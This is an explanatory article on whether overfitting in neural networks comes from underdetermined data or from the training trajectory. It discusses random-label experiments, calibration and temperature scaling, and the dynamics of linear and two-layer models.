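# Is overfitting a failure to generalise or a product of the training path?

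## Overfitting and the two explanations of it

A model overfits when it closely fits the examples it learned from but predicts new examples badly. Statisticians used the word for curves drawn through data points long before anyone applied it to neural networks, which are programs that use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into a prediction. The cause of overfitting in neural networks is disputed. One explanation is that the data did not determine the right answer and the network fitted accidental patterns in them. The other is that the same data would have produced a good network if training had started from different weights, used another method or stopped at another time.

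To build a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, developers might collect labelled photographs and divide them into training data, from which the network learns, and held-out data. They use some of the held-out data to make choices during development, such as when to stop training, and keep the rest, the test data, for a final check. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. With cross-entropy, the common choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training loss is the average penalty on the training examples, and the test loss is the average on unseen examples from the same source. Test error is a cruder measure, the share of unseen examples that the network gets wrong (or, where it predicts a quantity,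 the average squared error). The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

Training usually uses some form of gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The algorithm calculates how to change each weight to lower the training loss, moves all the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, and one pass through all the training data is an epoch. The path the weights take is the training trajectory. Ideally, it ends near a minimum, a setting at which no small change lowers the training loss further.

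An overparameterised network, one with more weights than training examples, usually has many minima with a training loss at or near zero. At such a minimum the network interpolates, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. Two interpolating networks give the same outputs on the training examples but can give different outputs on a new one. In practice developers can nearly always find weights that fit the training data, so *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats generalisation as a far bigger problem than fitting.

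### A description and a diagnosis

People use "overfitting" in two senses, often without distinguishing them. The descriptive sense is that test performance gets worse while the fit to the training data keeps improving. The term is also used as a diagnosis that the model has fitted noise, meaning labels that are wrong at random or coincidences in the sample that will not recur. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, uses the descriptive sense, defining overfitting as representing the data well without generalising to the process that generated them. The standard remedy, early stopping, also needs only the descriptive sense, because developers stop training when the loss on held-out data begins to rise. Schmidt notes that the justification for this practice is usually heuristic. *What is overfitting?* (2021), a philosophical abstract, makes a related distinction between a concept based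 on the difference between training and test error and one that ties generalisation to the simplicity of the model.

Classical statistics joined the description to the diagnosis with a U-shaped curve. Imagine fitting the same kind of model to many different samples from one source. For squared error, the expected error on a new point splits exactly into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

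Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to another, and noise is the part of the data that no model can predict. In the classical account, a simple model has high bias because it cannot express the pattern, and a complex one has high variance because it fits the quirks of its sample. Test error therefore falls and then rises as complexity grows.

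In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) sampled the function tanh(10x), a smooth step, at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and fitted polynomials of increasing degree by least squares. The largest error on the interval shrinks at first, then grows as the polynomials begin to swing wildly between the sample points near the two ends, an effect known since 1901. The samples contain no noise, so this is overfitting in the sense of failing to generalise but not in the narrower sense of fitting noise. Below degree 50 there are fewer coefficients than points, so exactly one polynomial minimises the squared error. Every method that runs to completion returns that polynomial, so the training path cannot be the cause of the swings. Above degree 50 many polynomials pass through all the points, and the error falls again.

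According to the U-shaped curve, networks with more weights than training examples should have done very badly on new data, but they did not. In his notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), Cosma Shalizi recalls finding this "very weird, even disturbing", and adds that there were earlier warning signs. Boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors, had already kept improving on new data after its fit to the training data stopped changing.

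### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) first reported the experiment that made the puzzle precise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished it with a review of later work in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They used CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. In a copy of the training set, they replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same networks on both versions with the same optimiser and settings. The random labels have no relation to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

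| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

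Zhang and colleagues found that networks could memorise random labels easily, with training taking longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning. The networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were randomised, the networks picked up the remaining signal and memorised the rest. They still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels until it reached 90%, the error rate expected from chance.

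Regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage complex solutions, improves test accuracy but doesn't prevent a network from fitting random labels. Switching off both random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. The drop on ImageNet was larger, around 18 percentage points, but with the regularisers on, the ImageNet network could still fit about 90% of the random labels.

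We cannot predict from capacity alone which trained networks will generalise. A network able to memorise 50,000 random labels has the same capacity when the labels are true. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, is a property of the class, not of the particular network that training finds, so it cannot distinguish the network that scored 85.75% from the one that scored 9.78%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. A CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a network with about 123,000 weights, a small fraction of Inception's count, could label all 50,000 training photographs correctly and all 10,000 test photographs wrongly, but ordinary training does not produce such a network.

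Later work suggests that a network can learn useful features while memorising random labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) trained networks on random labels while also cropping, flipping and recolouring the pictures. The internal features of a ResNet18, an image network, then supported 76.2% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 12.4% after training without these alterations and 40.6% before any training. Even when a label is random, giving the same label to a picture and its mirror image provides the network with real information. Researchers are still studying which solution a memorising network reaches. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) examines whether independently trained memorising networks make similar predictions on new pictures.

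### What each explanation predicts

According to the failure view, test performance is poor because the training data, objective and model were not enough to determine a solution that generalises. According to the path view, it is poor because of which solution the optimiser reached, or when it stopped, and a different training path on the same data would have produced a model that did well. Neither view originated in a single paper, and hardly anyone applies either to every case.

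Taken literally, the failure view is almost always true of an overparameterised network, since the terrible perfect fit described above is always consistent with the data. Experiments can settle the disagreement over whether training could practically have found a better solution on the same data. With fully random labels it could not, because the labels carry no information and no starting point, optimiser or stopping time will beat 10% test accuracy on CIFAR10. When the labels are true but the test score is disappointing, a better solution may or may not have been within reach.

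A third possibility is that the measure is misleading. Suppose a network gives the correct label of a photograph a probability of 0.1, and later in training a probability of 0.001. If its answer is wrong both times, test error is unchanged, but the loss on that photograph triples from 2.3 to 6.9. With enough cases like this, test loss rises even though the network's answers stay the same.

| What one changes | Failure view | Path view | Misleading measure |
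|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer | Test error stays high, or climbs as the network fits more noise | Test error can recover as the weights move to another solution, or was good at an earlier stopping point | Test loss climbs while test error holds steady or falls |
| New starting weights or optimiser, same data | Runs that fit equally well have similar test error | Runs that fit equally well have very different test error | Test loss differs between runs, test error much less |
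| More data, same procedure | Test error falls substantially, because the new examples rule out bad solutions | A poor route goes on lagging behind a good one | Test loss and test error improve at different rates |
| Average several trained networks | Little gain, because the networks share the errors that come from the data | Clear gain, because errors peculiar to each run cancel | Test loss improves far more than test error, because averaging tempers overconfident predictions |

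Some of these tests separate the two explanations better than others. The most direct is to change the starting weights or the optimiser while keeping the data fixed, provided that the runs fit the training data equally well. More data should help on either view, so the useful measurement is how much of the difference between training paths remains after adding it. A gain from averaging shows that part of the error varied from run to run, but not that any single run could have avoided it. Early stopping is the most ambiguous test. If stopping at epoch 20 gives a good network and stopping at epoch 200 gives a bad one, the path view is right that training passed through a good solution, but the failure view may still be right that noise in the labels caused the later damage.

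### Current positions

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, firmly support the training-path explanation, writing that generalisation "cannot be decoupled from the dynamics of training". They cite earlier research showing that test error varies with the distribution of the starting weights, the optimiser (even between optimisers that reach the same training error), settings such as step size and batch size, and when training stops. Their own mathematics covers simple two-layer networks on synthetic data, where useful learning comes early and overfitting much later. The overfitting occurs as the network interpolates noisy data, so noise is part of this explanation too.

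Against this, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, observe that generalisation is, to first order, robust to modest changes in optimiser, settings, network size and stopping rule. In one of their experiments, a ResNet-50, a larger image network, learned to classify pictures of clothing. It first fitted all the training data at about epoch 27 with SGD and about epoch 114 with Adam, another common optimiser, but test error stayed on a comparable scale. The path norm, a popular measure of complexity computed from the weights, was near 500 under SGD and between 0.01 and 1 under Adam. Some of the conflict with Montanari and Urbani is probably about magnitude, since a few points of accuracy are a strong effect when tuning an optimiser but a second-order one when explaining why networks generalise at all.

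In March 2025 Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that the random-label results never called for new theory. On this account a good learner combines a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, one that ranks solutions without forbidding any. Wilson relies on a guarantee that long predates the current networks. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

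test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples, the test error is the expected one, and P is the weight that one assigned to the solution before seeing the data. If P favours solutions that compress into few bits, ln(1/P) is roughly the number of bits times 0.69. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a solution that compresses to about 1,400 bits has a test error within ten percentage points of its training error. Memorising 50,000 random ten-way labels takes about 166,000 bits, the added term exceeds 1, and the guarantee is empty. So compressibility can separate the two CIFAR10 runs where capacity could not.

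Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR10 labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that computes its predictions from the data without training a network's weights step by step. It also fitted all the labels and did steadily worse on test data as more of them were wrong. This favours the view that overfitting is a failure to generalise when labels are noisy, because the same decline occurs without a training path.

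Wilson also claims that the optimiser's bias is not necessary for good generalisation, because settings that fit and generalise occupy far more volume than those that fit and fail to generalise. This is the volume hypothesis, and it contradicts a strong path view. The guarantee above cannot establish it, because the inequality holds for whatever solution training finds, with any optimiser, and does not explain why training found a compressible one.

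In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Ben Recht (2025) disputes the theory of overfitting itself. Recht accepts the split into bias and variance as an identity for squared error but denies that it is a tradeoff, because nothing in the mathematics makes one term grow when the other shrinks, and both can be zero. In a companion post, Recht lists lessons from standard courses, including that interpolating models won't generalise and that good test error requires regularisation, and calls them "terrible advice". Recht instead recommends collecting as much data as possible, splitting off a test set, finding many models that interpolate the training set, and keeping the one with the lowest test error. A commenter on the forum Tildes, in a thread titled *overfitting to theories of overfitting*, replied that teachers offer the tradeoff as an illustration and not as a law. That is fair for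 some classrooms, but not for the rules on Recht's list, which are stated without exceptions.

Recht's procedure is consistent with the path view, because choosing among interpolating models helps only if they perform differently on new data. But the models may differ in architecture as well as in training, and Recht does not claim to know why some perform well. He concedes that there is "a lot of magic" in the step that finds them. He also does not think prediction is easy, and he worries about failures that occur when the population changes, as when a radiology model stops working after a hospital replaces its X-ray machine.

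## When test loss rises but predictions do not get worse

A network's test loss can rise while its answers stay the same or even improve, because the cross-entropy penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. So it is worth checking that the network did get worse before asking whether the data or the training path was the cause.

A model with two classes shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it is right on 95% of test cases and equally confident every time, with a confidence score m that gives its chosen class a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). The penalty is ln(1 + e^−m) when the answer is right and ln(1 + e^m) when it is wrong, so

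test loss = 0.95·ln(1 + e^−m) + 0.05·ln(1 + e^m)

| Confidence score m | Probability of chosen class | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Test loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.227 | 95% |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.199 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 0.500 | 95% |

The loss is lowest at m = ln 19, about 2.94, where the stated probability equals the accuracy. Well beyond that point, each extra unit of m adds about 1 to the penalty on each wrong answer and barely changes the penalties on right answers, which are close to zero, so the loss rises by about 0.05. Even if accuracy rose to 98%, the loss at m = 10 would be 0.200, slightly higher than the lowest loss at 95%.

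### Why training raises confidence

A network that classifies every training example correctly still has a training loss above zero. It can lower that loss without changing any answer, simply by enlarging its weights so that m grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class from the sign of the total. They assumed linearly separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right, and no regularisation. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

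w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. Once the model fits an example, that example's pull on the weights shrinks in proportion to e^−m, so m grows at a rate proportional to e^−m, which makes it grow like log t.

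The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the direction of the weights, which alone determines the predictions, approaches that of the maximum-margin solution ŵ only at a rate of about 1/log t. Accuracy can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has become negligible. If ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually grow at least in proportion to log t. Gradient descent reaches the same direction from any starting weights, so in this setting the choice of starting weights cannot cause the late rise.

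Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation.

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
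| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss has the highest error of the six. The theorem covers multilayer networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer once the rest of the network has settled, so the results in the table are consistent with the theory but do not follow from it.

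If large weights inflate the test loss, removing their effect should make losses easier to compare. Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, tried this on networks in which multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales the outputs but doesn't change the predicted classes. To produce networks that fit equally well but generalise differently, they trained the networks first on CIFAR10 with varying shares of the labels scrambled, and then on the true labels. In a five-layer network, with the training loss held near 0.006, more initial scrambling led to worse final test performance.

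They then rescaled every layer's weights to size 1 and measured the losses again. For three-layer networks trained for 300 epochs, the test loss was now very close to 0.836 times the training loss plus 0.377, with an R² of 0.9998 (1 would be a perfect fit). This line passes almost exactly through the point where both losses are 2.30, the loss from giving ten classes equal probability. The rescaled networks' improvement over guessing was therefore about 84% as large on new photographs as on the training photographs.

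Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that deep networks generalise in the classical sense, with test loss close to training loss. It does not show that the networks generalise equally well.

After rescaling, a network trained on random labels also had nearly equal training and test losses, although it got every training label right and did no better than chance on new photographs. Rescaling removes the effect of distorted confidence on the loss, but it can hide a 90-point gap between training and test error.

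### A few examples account for the rise

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) give more direct evidence in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 for 350 epochs and tracked the test loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. Average test loss began to rise after epoch 150, when they cut the step size tenfold. The whole increase came from the misclassified images, on which the network became steadily more confident in its wrong answers, while loss on the correctly classified images kept falling.

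They also replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the correct class rises. Examples that the network already fits confidently therefore have less influence on the weights. With focal loss, test loss stayed low to the end of training, and the last layer's weights finished smaller than under cross-entropy. This is stronger evidence for the role of confidence than the matching curves alone.

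To see how common the pattern is, Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, trained 95 small networks on 5,000 images of handwritten digits until each fitted all of them. The hidden layer ranged from 7 to 2,000 units. In the narrow networks, validation loss rose and accuracy fell, as the classical account predicts. In the wider ones, loss and accuracy tended to rise together. They also rose together in many of a further 80 networks with different depths, optimisers, batch sizes and training sets (some of them pictures of clothing).

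Venter and colleagues examined four networks closely and found that loss fell for the vast majority of validation images but rose to extreme values for a small minority. They counted an image as an outlier when its loss lay far above the middle half of the distribution, using a standard statistical cutoff. The images with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, so the networks persistently handled the same images badly. Some weights grew over the same period, and Venter and colleagues suggest that these weights grew to fit peculiarities of individual training images. This would make the rise in loss a real form of overfitting, confined to a few cases.

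### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the mismatch by sorting predictions into 15 bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the band's number of predictions. This average is called the expected calibration error.

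Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's raw class scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and no positive T changes which class scores highest. In the two-class example, dividing m = 10 by 3.4 brings the loss from 0.500 back to 0.199.

On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut a 110-layer ResNet's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% and its test loss from 1.4978 to 1.0442. Its test error stayed at 27.83%, because temperature scaling doesn't change which class the network ranks highest. In a variant of this network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose during training.

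Applying temperature scaling at every epoch and plotting the remaining loss can help show why a loss curve turns upward. If the rise disappears, the network was becoming overconfident while its ranking of the possible answers remained as informative as before. If the rise remains, uniform overconfidence cannot explain it. The test is fair because it adjusts only a single number, T, which carries no information about which class is which. More flexible corrections can overfit, as happened when Guo and colleagues fitted a full matrix of adjustments on CIFAR-100 and the same ResNet's test error rose to 38.77%.

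*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives this test a mathematical basis. It splits the expected loss into refinement error, which remains after the best possible remapping of the model's probabilities, and calibration error, which that remapping removes. The loss after temperature scaling estimates the refinement error. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither error.

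Over ten runs, stopping at the lowest ordinary validation loss gave an average accuracy of 94.6%, and stopping at the lowest rescaled loss gave 95.1%. On CIFAR-100 the choice made almost no difference to accuracy (73.2% and 73.0%), although stopping at the lowest rescaled loss gave a lower test loss after scaling. One temperature cannot correct every pattern of miscalibration, and a small validation set can make the estimate inaccurate. Calibration also does not always deteriorate first. In a simplified model that Berta and colleagues analysed, refinement error could reach its minimum before calibration error did when only a few inputs were informative.

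The difference between the two curves matters in fine-tuning, where developers continue training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *StutterStigma-TR*, Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026) fine-tuned a Turkish language model to classify social media posts about stuttering as stigmatising, neutral or supportive. Each run used 4,333 posts for training and 482 for validation. Averaged over three runs, validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but the macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every class equally, peaked at epoch 15. With two classes instead of three, the loss was again lowest at epoch 4 and the score peaked at epoch 11.

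Dölek and Sadeghzadeh also compared two regularisation settings across five runs each. Under the first, validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 1.4 on average and had risen by 2.061 by epoch 20. Under the second, it reached its minimum at epoch 3.4 and rose by only 0.301. The second setting removed about 85% of the rise in loss, but the best classification score barely changed, from 75.93% to 75.76%. They did not rescale the probabilities, so it remains an inference that overconfidence caused the rise. Overconfidence also could not explain the large failure to generalise in the final three-class model, which scored 99% on its training posts and 76% on validation posts.

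In language model pretraining, too, scores on other tasks can keep improving after validation loss starts to rise, according to *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). Averaging several networks can also reverse an apparent decline in performance.

### When the deterioration is real

Bad probabilities are a real failure wherever someone uses them. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its network is unsure whether there is an obstacle ahead, and a diagnostic system that should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Neither safeguard would work if the network were 99.99% confident in its mistakes, even if its accuracy had never been higher. Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a rising test loss correctly reflects this kind of damage and is misleading only when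 taken as evidence that the network's answers are getting worse.

Fine-tuned language models have the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports an experiment in which models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 on a test of truthfulness. In one setting, standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, by 14.7 points. That score also worsens when a model gives more wrong answers, so the figure does not separate worse confidence estimates from lost accuracy. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), confidence often rose from one epoch to the next while the quality of the output fell.

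The failure view and the path view each explain part of overconfidence. Stopping training earlier would often have given better probabilities, as the path view predicts. But once a network fits its training data, greater confidence always lowers cross-entropy on that data further, so the objective also contributes, as the failure view allows. When Mukhoti and colleagues stopped cross-entropy training early, at the point of best calibration, test error was significantly higher. Temperature scaling avoids this increase in error, though they note that it does not keep a model calibrated when the data change.

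Growing weights can also accompany a real loss of accuracy. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, simulated a linear classifier with 2,000 inputs, 1,000 training examples and noisy labels. Test loss and test error were both close to the best achievable at a well-chosen stopping time, then rose as the classifier began to fit every label. The weights were approaching the maximum-margin solution, as Soudry and colleagues had proved they would, but with noisy labels that solution was poor. Temperature scaling could not have corrected the errors, because it does not change which label the classifier predicts.

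*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a smaller decline. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60% and validation accuracy fell from 74.77% to 73.60%. The paper attributes the rising validation loss to overconfidence. That may account for most of the rise, but overconfidence alone cannot lower accuracy.

We can rule out overconfidence as the full explanation only if accuracy falls over the same epochs in which the loss rises, and the fall persists and exceeds chance variation. With 10,000 test photographs and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. With 482 posts and 76% accuracy, it is about 1.9 points, so chance could mask a modest decline or produce a false one in a single run. Repeated runs help, as does checking whether the loss still rises after temperature scaling.

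Even a confirmed fall in accuracy may explain little of the rise in test loss. Suppose the two-class model's accuracy drops from 95% to 94% as m climbs from 2.94 to 10. Test loss triples, from 0.199 to 0.600. Temperature scaling would reduce it to 0.227, so the drop in accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the rise.

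## How test error falls and then rises during training

Linear regression is the simplest case of a genuine rise in test error. The model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs, and its loss is the squared error, so there is no confidence score to distort the loss. Its training trajectory also has an exact formula, which shows when the model learns each part of the solution.

### Linear regression, one direction at a time

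Take n examples, each an input x with a target y, and a model that predicts w·x. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so at every instant the weights move down the slope of the loss, here half the average squared error. If ŵ is the least-squares solution, where that error is lowest, the weights obey

dw/dt = −S(w − ŵ)

where S is the sample covariance matrix, a record of how the training inputs vary. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the inputs vary without being correlated with one another, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the amount of variation along direction i. Measured along these directions, the equation splits into separate ones, dw_i/dt = −λ_i(w_i − ŵ_i). From a start at zero the solution is

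w_i(t) = ŵ_i(1 − e^(−λ_i t))

Each weight covers about 63% of the distance to its final value by time 1/λ_i, so the weights converge sooner along directions in which the training inputs vary more.

Noise in the targets causes the largest weight errors in the directions that training fits last. If the noise has variance σ², the least-squares weight ŵ_i differs from the true weight by a random amount with variance σ²/(nλ_i). When σ²/n is 0.01, the typical difference is 0.1 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 1.0 for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

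Suppose there are only these two directions, with true weights (1, 0.1) and a least-squares solution of (1.05, 1.1). New inputs have variance 1 in each direction and are uncorrelated (an identity population covariance). For a model with weights (w₁, w₂), the excess test error, meaning the squared error on top of the unavoidable noise, is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 0.1)².

| Training time | First weight | Second weight | Training error above its minimum | Excess test error |
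|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.115 | 1.010 |
| 5 | 1.043 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 9.5 | 1.050 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 1.050 | 0.695 | 0.002 | 0.357 |
| Limit | 1.050 | 1.100 | 0 | 1.0025 |

By time 5 the first weight has almost reached its final value, and 99% of the possible reduction in training error has happened. The remaining 1% comes from fitting the second weight, which raises the test error almost back to its starting value. A mistake in the second weight adds little to the error on the training inputs, because they hardly vary in that direction, but it adds a hundred times as much to the error on new inputs.

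Both eigenvalues are positive, so the loss has exactly one minimum, as with Trefethen's polynomials below degree 50, and the poor endpoint can't be the result of reaching the wrong one. The failure view describes this endpoint correctly, since the data barely determine the second weight and minimising the loss gives a noisy estimate of it. The path view is also partly right, because the same run passed through an excellent model at about time 9.5.

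Whether stopping early helps depends on the true weights, which the training data do not fully determine. If the true second weight were 1 instead of 0.1, stopping at time 5 would leave an excess error of 0.897, while training to the end would leave 0.0125. Different noise could make the training examples identical in the two cases, and the trajectory would then be identical too. Stopping early with weights that start at zero in effect assumes that the poorly supported weights are small.

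The excess error also depends on where the weights start. If the second weight began at 2, the excess error at time 5 would be 3.45, far higher than at the endpoint.

### Overtraining is worst when model and data match in size

A sample eigenvalue of 0.01 in a direction where new inputs have variance 1 may look contrived. It is common when the number of examples is close to the number of weights, as Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out. They let a "teacher", a linear model with random weights, generate noisy targets, and trained a "student" of the same form on them. For a student that starts at zero, the average excess error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is

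(signal variance)·e^(−2λt) + (noise variance/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))²

The first term is signal that the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks. The second is noise that the student has absorbed, and it grows towards a ceiling that is highest for the smallest eigenvalues. For that direction alone, the best time to stop is

t = (1/λ)·ln(1 + λ·SNR)

where SNR is the signal variance divided by the noise variance. Cleaner data justify longer training. But all the directions share one clock, so any single stopping time is a compromise between them.

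Early stopping can do nearly as well as the best possible method, which in this setting, with Gaussian signal and noise, is a well-tuned penalty on the squared size of the weights. When the signal variance was five times the noise variance and the initial weights were small, the error of early stopping was within 3% of that optimum. With large initial weights it was no longer close, because training had to stop before the influence of those weights had faded.

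The spread of eigenvalues depends on the ratio of examples to weights. In the units that Advani and colleagues use, a student with twice as many examples as weights has no eigenvalue below about 0.17. With half as many examples as weights, half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest are above about 0.09. With equal numbers of examples and weights, many eigenvalues are close to zero but none equals it, so the noise term grows without limit as training continues and test error becomes very large.

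Exact zeros do not cause this harm. No training input varies in those directions, so gradient descent never moves the weights along them. The student therefore cannot absorb noise there, but it also cannot learn anything, which adds a fixed amount of error. Its weights in those directions keep their initial values, which is another reason to start with small weights.

Advani and colleagues then simulated nonlinear networks. The teacher had 30 hidden units, there were 300 training examples, and the noise was as strong as the signal. They trained only the output weights of students with between 1 and 16,326 hidden units, with 50 runs at each size. Overtraining peaked at around 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equalled the number of examples. The error at the best stopping time kept falling as the students grew, up to the largest student.

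With very long training instead, the best student had about 60 hidden units. Training both layers widened the gap further. A student with 34,430 hidden units did well with early stopping, but without it the best size was about five units. Networks trained to tell handwritten sevens from nines followed the same trends.

These results count against the simplest version of the failure view, in which a network overfits because it has too many weights for its data. A student with 54 times as many hidden units as examples passed through good solutions during training, and they were better than any that smaller students reached. Noise still limited what early stopping could achieve. It brought the largest students almost no benefit when the signal variance was ten times the noise variance, because their test error hardly rose later in training. When the signal was a hundred times weaker than the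 noise, even the best stopping time gave a poor model.

### How a two-layer network learns a feature and loses it

A linear model takes its inputs as given. Neural networks also learn features, the combinations of inputs that matter for the task, and Montanari and Urbani set out to describe how overfitting affects them. Their network is

f(x) = (1/m)·Σ a_i·σ(w_i·x)

with m hidden neurons. Each neuron has a direction w_i of length 1 and an output weight a_i, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers. The target depends on them only through one hidden direction u, as y = φ(u·x) + noise, so the network has to discover u.

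All output weights start at the same moderate value, and training is gradient flow on the squared error. The width m, the input dimension d and the number of examples n are all large, with the ratio n/(md) held fixed. The main illustration uses a ratio of 0.3, or about three examples for every ten weights.

To make this solvable, Montanari and Urbani treat each example's fitting error as a random function of the weights and replace it with a Gaussian function with the same mean and covariance. They then apply dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes a very large system through a few averages. The result is not a proof about the original network, but simulations of real two-layer networks with 200 inputs, trained by SGD, closely followed the predicted curves. For large m, the theory gives three regimes.

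| Training time | Average output weight | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | Stays moderate | Fall together as the network finds the hidden direction |
| Between 1 and m | Grows, but stays well below √m | Training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly level |
| Of order m and beyond | Reaches the order of √m | Training error goes to zero, test error rises |

The delay occurs because the output weights grow slowly. A theorem Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 implies that a network of this kind can fit pure noise only if its average output weight is at least of order √m. After the network has learned the hidden direction, the remaining pull towards larger output weights is only of order 1/m, so it takes a time of order m to have much effect. The rest of the network adjusts quickly to the current size of the output weights.

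The same growth explains the loss of the feature, which Montanari and Urbani call unlearning. The neurons have a common output weight, a, and their alignment with u, v, is 1 if they all point along u and 0 if they are unrelated to it. When v is small, the part of the output that follows the target has a size of roughly a times v, while the target has a size of order 1. Once a has grown to √m, an alignment of order 1 would make the output far too large, so v has to shrink to about 1/√m.

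The responses that depend on v² or higher powers, which had captured the curved part of φ, then become negligible. The network ends up no better than a method with fixed features that were never adapted to u. Montanari and Urbani's formula for fixed output weights gives a late test loss between about 0.13 and 0.15 for one of their examples. The network had earlier reached 0.045, the loss that noise alone would cause.

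If the output weights start at the scale of √m, the network learns only the best linear approximation to the target in the first phase and never learns the hidden direction. The data are the same, so whether training ever reaches a good solution depends here on the starting weights. This is stronger evidence that overfitting is a product of the training path than the late rise in test error, which occurs because the network is fitting noise.

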